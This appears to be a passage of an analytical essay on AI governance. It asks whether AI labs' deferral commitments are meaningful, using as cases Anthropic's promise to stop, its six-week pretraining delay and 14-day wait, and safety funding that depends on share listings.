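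Missing public detail is weak evidence that a deferral is empty, because sound deferrals often lack it too. Suppose that nine in ten empty deferrals come with no published result, but so do six in ten sound ones. An outsider who began at even odds should then put the chance that the deferral is empty at 0.6. Suppose the outsider next asks the group in confidence, and it still can't name a result. If that happens with eight in ten empty deferrals and one in ten sound ones, the probability rises to 0.92. These figures are invented, but they show why it is worth asking before accusing anyone. A group that can't name a result will usually have no date for one either, so the missing date adds little further evidence.

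### Amodei's promise to stop

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he wants the industry to slow down but calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. He adds to the third reason that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

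The promise specifies no result, date or judge. It also depends on the belief that AI can be made safe, which is very hard to disprove. If one method fails, another might work, so no number of failures can rule it out. Companies struggle to abandon projects for much the same reason. It would be easier to test whether Anthropic can make its next model safe by the day it plans to start training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Without the argument, readers can't tell which findings would count against that claim.

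Still, Amodei thinks that continuing at a slower pace is better on present evidence, so his promise isn't a deferral and doesn't need option value to justify it. It would be a deferral if he had said that stopping looks better but that he is waiting to be sure. Anthropic's formal policy also already sets thresholds, including the one for accelerating research, so a remark in brackets is an odd place to look for the company's stopping rule. The remark gives outsiders little assurance, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has no private criteria.

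Lifland, replying for the AI Futures Project, disagrees with Amodei about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and Lifland reads him as thinking that a slowdown within the United States would probably be enough. Lifland thinks making AI safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore require an international agreement. He doesn't believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. Anthropic could use this disagreement to set the missing trigger by writing down what it expects to know about alignment by the end of 2028, who outside the company would judge whether it met that expectation, and what it would stop doing if it didn't.

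### The six-week delay and the 14-day wait

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) covered the news in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced the key paragraph in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. There, Amodei says the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. The delay, from November to January, was mainly to give the company time to improve both, and no incident had prompted the decision.

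This delay is for preparation rather than for gathering evidence, so the value of information is the wrong measure. The delay is worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to do work that it would otherwise have done too late or not at all. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley points out that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, which suggests that it means to use the time. An outsider would want to know how Anthropic will decide in January whether it has met the standard. The delay is "at least" six weeks, so it could run longer, but the paragraph contains no explanation of what would extend it.

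In Lifland's model, the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since a company can lose much of its lead without much effect on when somebody builds a dangerous system. For the example group, three more days would raise the in-time probability by less than half a percentage point. But Lifland's figure measures only how much time the delay gives everyone else, and Amodei's stated purpose was to make one model safer.

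For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei presents this wait as an experiment and a first step, and proposes that the law should require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer hopelessly inadequate. Even if six more generations of models followed once AI began to improve itself rapidly, which he considers optimistic, the waits would total 84 days. Lifland projects that the wait would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by only about four weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout, but he still welcomes it, partly as practice.

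An experiment should have possible results that would lead to different actions. Anthropic might learn how much the wait slows its research, or testers might find a dangerous flaw before the model helps to build its successor. In the second case, the test's two questions are whether testers can find the flaw within 14 days and whether Anthropic would extend the wait if they did. METR's assessment of research at Anthropic took eleven weeks. That task was broader than testing a single model, but it suggests that a thorough outside review would fit into the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law and not into the 14 he has adopted. Two weeks may be enough for automated tests that the company has prepared in advance. If Anthropic published what it would do after a good, bad or unclear outcome, outsiders could tell whether the wait was a check on the model or only a fixed pause.

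### Waiting for share listings

Some organizations are waiting for money. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, chief executive of the foundation Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned share listings. That is four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Berger presented the figure as a model's output, not a commitment, and it covers philanthropy of every kind. Coefficient Giving already funds work on AI safety, including Redwood Research, one of the organizations that investigated the Hugging Face attack for OpenAI.

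Such a wait has a purpose even if the group learns nothing from the listings, because more money can improve a strategy without changing anyone's beliefs. The group should stop calling this option value and ask whether the money will come in time and how much more the group could achieve with it.

Suppose the money would make the example group's campaign m times as effective under short timelines, but the group has to wait for it. Waiting is then better than starting now only if m × q is above 1. If the money takes six months on average to arrive and the group then needs four months to act, q is 0.48, so the money would have to make the campaign more than twice as effective. Even then, the group could usually start a small campaign now and expand it later. It has a reason to wait only if a weak start would do harm, for example by using up its one chance to make an impression on legislators.

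Anthropic has already listed, so part of this wait is over. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that the company's shares, first sold at $83, were trading at almost $99 on the day of Amodei's essay. But donations can take longer, because employees and early investors usually have to wait some months before they can sell, and then they have to decide what to support. A group that has been telling its board "after the listing" should now say how much money it expects, from which donor and in which month.

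Stan is mainly concerned that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' share prices. The problem is worse for a group that wants to slow frontier development, because its success might well reduce the value of the shares that fund it. Donors who have sold their shares and set the money aside would be safer to rely on than donors who plan to sell gradually.

A listing can also produce evidence, because a company that sells shares to the public has to disclose risks it might otherwise keep private. Anthropic, for example, disclosed in its filing that it had met its acceleration threshold. A group waiting for a listing should say whether it wants the money or the disclosures. If it wants the disclosures, it can read them the day they appear and has no reason to wait for the money before deciding.
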